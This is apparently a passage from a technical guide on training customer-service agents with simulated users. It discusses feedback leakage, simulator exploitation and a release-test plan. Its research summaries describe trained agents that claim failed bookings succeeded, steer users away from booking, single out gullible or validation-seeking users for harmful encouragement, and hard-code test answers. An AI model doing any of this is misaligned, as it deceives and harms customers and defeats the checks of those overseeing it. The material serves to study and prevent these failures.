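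As a safeguard, the builder should give the coach the service rules and require evidence for every claim in its note. "The order was paid with a gift card" is acceptable because it appears in the order record. "The customer would rather not verify their identity" might be true, but it doesn't justify breaking a rule. The builder should also train one version with notes based only on the public conversation. If that version does equally well, the builder can leave out the private thoughts. *MIMESIS* compared coaching with no coaching, so its results don't show how much the private thoughts contributed.

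**The feedback can give away the answer.** In one of Song, Chen and colleagues' grid puzzles, the critique listed every square on the route to the destination, and the model followed that route on its second attempt. Some methods deliberately give the teacher the answer. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes self-distillation in which the teacher's context includes a verified solution or the correct answer.

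This does less harm when the agent could have worked out the answer from the information it had. The grid contains everything needed to find the route, so the model can learn how to find it. In the shop, the agent can't work out in advance that this customer will accept a refund. Feedback that reveals this could encourage guessing, just as a critic that sees the user brief could.

To prevent this, the builder should write feedback using only the service rules, the conversation and facts that the agent's tools could have returned. Software can trace each name, amount and payment method in the repaired turn to something in the agent's context. A stronger check is to change the hidden fact so that the customer refuses any refund, then confirm that the agent's turns stay the same until the customer reveals the difference. The final test must also run without feedback, as it does in *MulFeRL*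 (2026), a related method for learning from written feedback.

**A repaired attempt can pass for the wrong reason.** Feedback such as "expected 80, got 100" reveals the number that passes the test, so the agent could write a special case that returns 80 for jackets instead of fixing the calculation. An agent that reads "the gift card should hold $80" could issue the refund without asking, and only the consent condition would detect the mistake.

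More retries make this worse. If a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad attempts at random, an agent that can't solve the task has a 41% chance of getting at least one of five retries accepted, compared with 10% for a single retry. A builder should allow only one or two retries and record how many each accepted example took.

The repaired attempt should also pass checks whose results never appeared in the feedback. For the refund code, one check could be returning the belt, which should credit $20. For order 481, the builder could change the order record so that the customer paid by credit card, then run the trained agent again. The agent should offer the credit card. If it still offers the gift card, it has memorized the correction instead of learning the rule.

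Verified retries are the best place for the shop to start because the verifier already identifies the broken condition, a person can read each repaired turn before training, and the method doesn't depend on the simulator's thoughts. SDPO is worth trying if the agent rarely succeeds on the first try but can repair its mistakes when given feedback. Coaching notes are better suited to preferences that no condition covers, such as a customer's dislike of long explanations.

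## Testing the trained agent with new users and real people

Imitation, preference pairs, reinforcement learning and corrections can all raise an agent's score with the simulated customer it practised on. Real customers behave differently, so the agent may have learned only how to handle that simulator. Developers can check this by testing the agent with simulators not used in its training, and then with people.

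### How an agent can learn its simulator

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its replies are. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, describes training with the same simulated customer at two temperatures, 0.1 and 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1, where the customer was more predictable, earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, but it became less competent at the tasks. This decline is better evidence that the agent exploited the simulator than the high rewards are, because a predictable customer may simply be easier to serve. The paper's remedy is a more varied simulator.

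Small differences between simulated and real customers can also add up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on the resulting error:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σᵢ (H − i)δᵢ, for i = 0 to H − 1.

J_real and J_sim are the agent's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and H is the number of turns. Each δᵢ measures how much the simulator's behavior at turn i differs from a real user's. Early differences count most because they affect every later turn. If δᵢ is the same at every turn, the limit grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

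That growth assumes a reward at every turn. When the only reward comes at the end, as with order 481 and in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the conversation's length. Suppose the simulator matches a real customer's behavior with 95% probability at each of eight replies. The whole conversation then matches at least 66% of the time, so the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers can differ by at most 34 percentage points. The gap could be much smaller, since many differences in wording don't change the outcome.

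### Pressure, early disclosure and approval

An agent can exploit a simulated customer who gives in too easily. With order 481, it might repeat an offer of store credit until the simulator accepts, even though the brief rules this out. This matters most in sales and negotiation, where the customer's agreement is the goal. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang and colleagues trained retail and hiring agents with either DeepSeek-R1 as the user or their own simulator, which is harder to pressure. Agents trained with their simulator did better, especially with assertive customers on a budget and with cautious experts.

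Agents can also come to rely on the simulator giving away information too early, and never learn to ask for it. *EAU* (2026), which presents a training method for agents that work with users, lists leaked answers, unreliable rewards and failure to follow instructions among the main faults of user simulators.

A third problem is that simulated customers can be too easy to please. Lin and Tomlin, in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, describe a simulated shopper told to find the best entry-level espresso machine. It accepts almost any reasonable suggestion because its prompt gives it no reason to refuse. A real buyer might think about cleaning the machine every week or getting a replacement part. An agent trained with the simulated shopper has little reason to ask about either.

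*PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with real and simulated users and found a related difference in sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The models were more sycophantic than the real users, but the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, from their first reply onwards. When the user was a real person, both sides also tended to become more sycophantic together, whereas in simulation the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss how an agent and a real person encourage each other's sycophancy.

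### When the user's approval is the reward

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what an agent can learn from simulated approval. It used four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky decisions, and political questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 openings. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters played the agent. Another copy of it rated the responses from 1 to 10 as the user would, except in the advice conversations, which GPT-4o-mini rated. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The agent trained on these labels with KTO, held new conversations and trained again.

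The booking conversations most resemble the shop example. The booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned it. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to raise doubts about the trip, or to continue as if it had never called the tool. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four kinds of conversation.

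In the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the agent learned to identify them from background notes. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The notes described these users as gullible, but the agent could also learn to identify them when the only difference was their favorite color. In another test, half of the users were exploitable, but the conversation openings didn't distinguish them, so the agent had to identify them as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

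Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples improved the agent's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent then learned to steer users away from booking at all.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn through training to find and exploit a small minority of users who reward bad behavior. It doesn't show how many real people would reward such behavior, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users do so, and conversations lasted only one or two turns.

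A later experiment shows that the harm can also spread to everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give emotional support, using the simulated user's emotional state as the reward. They varied the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the agents on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half written by people the community had judged to be at fault.

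The original model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users hardly changed this rate, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to their share. Asking the agent to be honest helped only a little, as the rate rose by 11 points among posters who asked for honesty and 13 points among those who made no request.

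The agent singled out validation-seekers only when the training conversations stated the user's goal. In that case, it endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other at-fault posters. When the goal was hidden, it became more lenient with everyone. This fits the earlier results, in which an agent with background notes targeted particular users, while one without them also harmed some other users.

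Replacing the user's emotion score with an independent judge didn't solve the problem. The judge saw neither the user's private goal nor the emotion score, but it still read the user's replies. With the judge, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty was 13 points higher when half of the users wanted validation than when none did. With the original reward, it was 17 points higher. A judge that reads a user's enthusiastic replies may therefore pass on that user's bias.

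### What a state check prevents

A state check bases the agent's reward on what happened in the environment instead of the customer's opinion. This table compares customer ratings with state-check rewards for order 481. The ratings are plausible guesses, and the rewards use the task's five conditions.

| What the agent does | Simulated customer's likely rating | Reward from the five conditions |
|---|---|---|
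| Gets an error from the refund tool but says that the refund went through | High | 0 |
| Persuades the customer to keep the jacket | High, if the customer is easily persuaded | 0 |
| Explains that size M is out of stock, gets consent and refunds the jacket | Moderate, because the customer wanted an exchange | 1 |
| Repeats the refund offer until the customer agrees, then refunds the jacket | Moderate or low | 1 |
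| Makes the correct refund after the customer mentions it in the first message | High | 1 |

A verifiable reward limits the exploitation of simulated users but does not eliminate it. When the reward is approval, the agent can earn more by telling the lie in the first row than by serving the customer honestly, while the state check gives no reward for the lie. But in the last two rows, a customer who gives in or reveals too much can still help the agent earn a full reward, because the customer's replies influence the final state.

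### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

New tasks with the same simulated user are a weak test of an agent, because habits that exploit that user will keep working. It is better to test the agent with different simulated users. *MIMESIS* compares two agents trained by the same method, one with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator. It then tests both agents with nine other simulators in eight environments, three of which were not used in training.

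| Simulated user in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 | +4.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 | +1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | 29.73 | +3.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 | +4.55 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | 28.21 | +3.70 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | 29.76 | +2.17 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | 29.27 | +3.59 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | 30.67 | +3.71 |
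| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | 29.00 | +4.28 |
| Average | 26.10 | 29.54 | +3.44 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine users, even GPT-5.6, which might have been expected to favor the agent trained with its predecessor. The nine results aren't independent, though, because the same two agents did the same tasks each time. The comparison also leaves out the untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much training with either simulator improved the agent.

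This result suggests that a simulator can be a poor stand-in for people by some measures and still provide useful practice, since MIMESIS came last among the six simulators in the audit by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues. However, all nine test users were language models, so the agents could rank differently with real customers.

### Testing with real people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of simulator made a difference to people. They trained copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters as general assistants and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators used the same underlying model with 14 billion parameters:

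- a role-playing model that received a goal and instructions to act like a user;
- a role-playing model whose opening message came from a real conversation;
- a role-playing model with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user;
- a learned simulator, fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, much like UserLM.

Conversations had up to five user messages. Two language models, given the user's goal, then scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and GRPO used the average of their scores as the reward. None of the rewards came from a program checking a final state.

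In the human study, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic and used two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there. The study compared the original assistant with one trained with the simplest role-player and one trained with the learned simulator.

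People chose the role-play-trained assistant over the original 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so this training made no detectable difference to their preferences. They chose the assistant trained with the learned simulator over the original 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and over the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%). They often described the learned-simulator assistant's responses as more personal and aware of the context, though some found them too long.

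Simulated tests only partly predicted these choices. The first three rows below give the judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test user | Original assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
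| People: chosen over the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when tested with that same role-player, but people didn't prefer it. The role-player also rated the two trained assistants almost equally, although people preferred the other one. The new simulator, trained on conversations from another period with other assistants, correctly ranked the assistant people preferred first. But it also gave the role-play-trained assistant a 12-point gain that people's choices didn't reflect.

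Suh and colleagues suggest that testing across simulators can be a practical substitute for testing with people. Their evidence supports using this method to choose between assistants more than to measure how much better one is, and people compared only three assistants in their study.

The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The original assistant met 51.1% of the tasks' criteria. Training with the three role-players raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, while training with the learned simulator raised it to 61.5%. Using a larger model for the role-player with personas didn't produce a significant gain, but a learned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the result significantly, to 64.8%. More realistic role-playing therefore helped on this benchmark, but the human study didn't include the improved role-players.

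The CollabLLM user study showed that training with role-playing simulators can also produce gains that people notice. CollabLLM used a different assistant model, reward and training method, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

The simulator's effect could be smaller for a shop agent. On WildBench, the learned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer largely determines the result. Order 481 also has a correct result, but the agent needs information and consent from the customer to reach it. Suh and colleagues leave tool-using agents like those in τ-bench to future work.

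### Keeping the simulator realistic

A simulator can become less realistic during training even if it never changes, because the changing agent creates situations that weren't in the simulator's training data. For instance, an agent that starts pressuring customers may expose weaknesses in the simulator that didn't matter when the agent was polite.

Wang and colleagues calibrate their simulator by fine-tuning it on examples of user behavior. Despite the name, their Calibrated Interactive RL does this only once, before the agent's training, and then freezes the simulator. They tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 agent on document editing and mathematics. The editing score measures how closely the final text matches the wording of a reference:

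| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Stored conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with an uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with a calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the agent worse at editing than before. Wang and colleagues blame simulators that accept bad work or reveal the answer. With the calibrated simulator, the agent did not get worse at editing. It did slightly better than with training on stored conversations, but that difference could be chance.

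These results don't show that the calibrated simulator behaved like people. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced the examples of "human" behavior, played the user in the final test, and judged the mathematics answers. Training with an imitation of the test user should improve the agent's results even if neither the imitation nor the test user resembled a person. The simulated users also had access to the correct answer, so part of the gain in mathematics could come from the agent getting better at drawing hints from them.

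Other methods keep adjusting the training setup during training. *EAU* has a separate agent read the training conversations and revise the simulator, environment and training settings. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) applies a similar idea when training the simulator itself. When a fixed model judged how natural the simulator sounded, the simulator reached the maximum score within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in shorter conversations. The remedy was to retrain the judge periodically on the simulator's latest conversations.

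For the shop, a simpler option is to start some practice conversations from real customer transcripts and simulate only the next few turns. Suh and colleagues suggest this as one way to limit drift. If a builder revises the simulator during training, the agent's scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. A separate test with fixed simulators would show whether the agent is still improving.

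### A release test for the shop agent

This plan compares a new agent with the one it would replace. The numbers are suggestions, and the last column lists results that should stop the release.

| Stage | Test | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 100 tasks with situations that weren't in training, 8 attempts each | The new agent succeeds less often or less reliably than the old one |
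| New simulators | The same tasks with 3 unfamiliar simulators, at least one trained on human messages | The gain disappears with 2 of the 3 |
| Matched customers | 50 pairs of simulated customers who differ in one trait, such as how trusting they are | The agent misleads or pressures one type of customer more |
| Real people | 50 easy, medium and hard tasks, with 3 people per task for each agent | The agent makes an unauthorized refund or falsely claims success, or its success rate is more than 11 points lower |

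The verifier should check consent and the final state throughout, and someone should read a sample of conversations for false statements. The builder should use the new simulators only for the final test, because repeatedly choosing the version of the agent that scores best with them would tune it to those simulators too.

The human stage needs 300 sessions, or 150 per agent, with participants who don't know which agent they are using. This would cost about $1,000 at the time and pay estimated for the simulator audit. The margin of error on the difference between the agents is about 11 points, so if the new agent's success rate drops by less than that, the builder needs to run more sessions before release. If success rises clearly in simulation but not with people, the builder has little reason to replace the old agent and should check the simulator first.

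Results by difficulty are less precise, with a margin of error of around 20 points when each agent has about 50 sessions per level. A large drop on hard tasks should still stop the release, whatever the average. Customer ratings should go in a separate column because they often differ from the verifier's scores.

Even an agent that performs perfectly in tests with people could still have rare but serious failures. If the new agent makes no unauthorized refunds in 150 sessions, it could still make them in as many as 2% of conversations. If the agent mistreats only a particular 2% of customers, there is a 5% chance that the sample contains none of them. Tests with matched simulated customers help because they check for this kind of targeting directly. After release, the shop could require an employee to approve the agent's refunds until it has handled many more real conversations.
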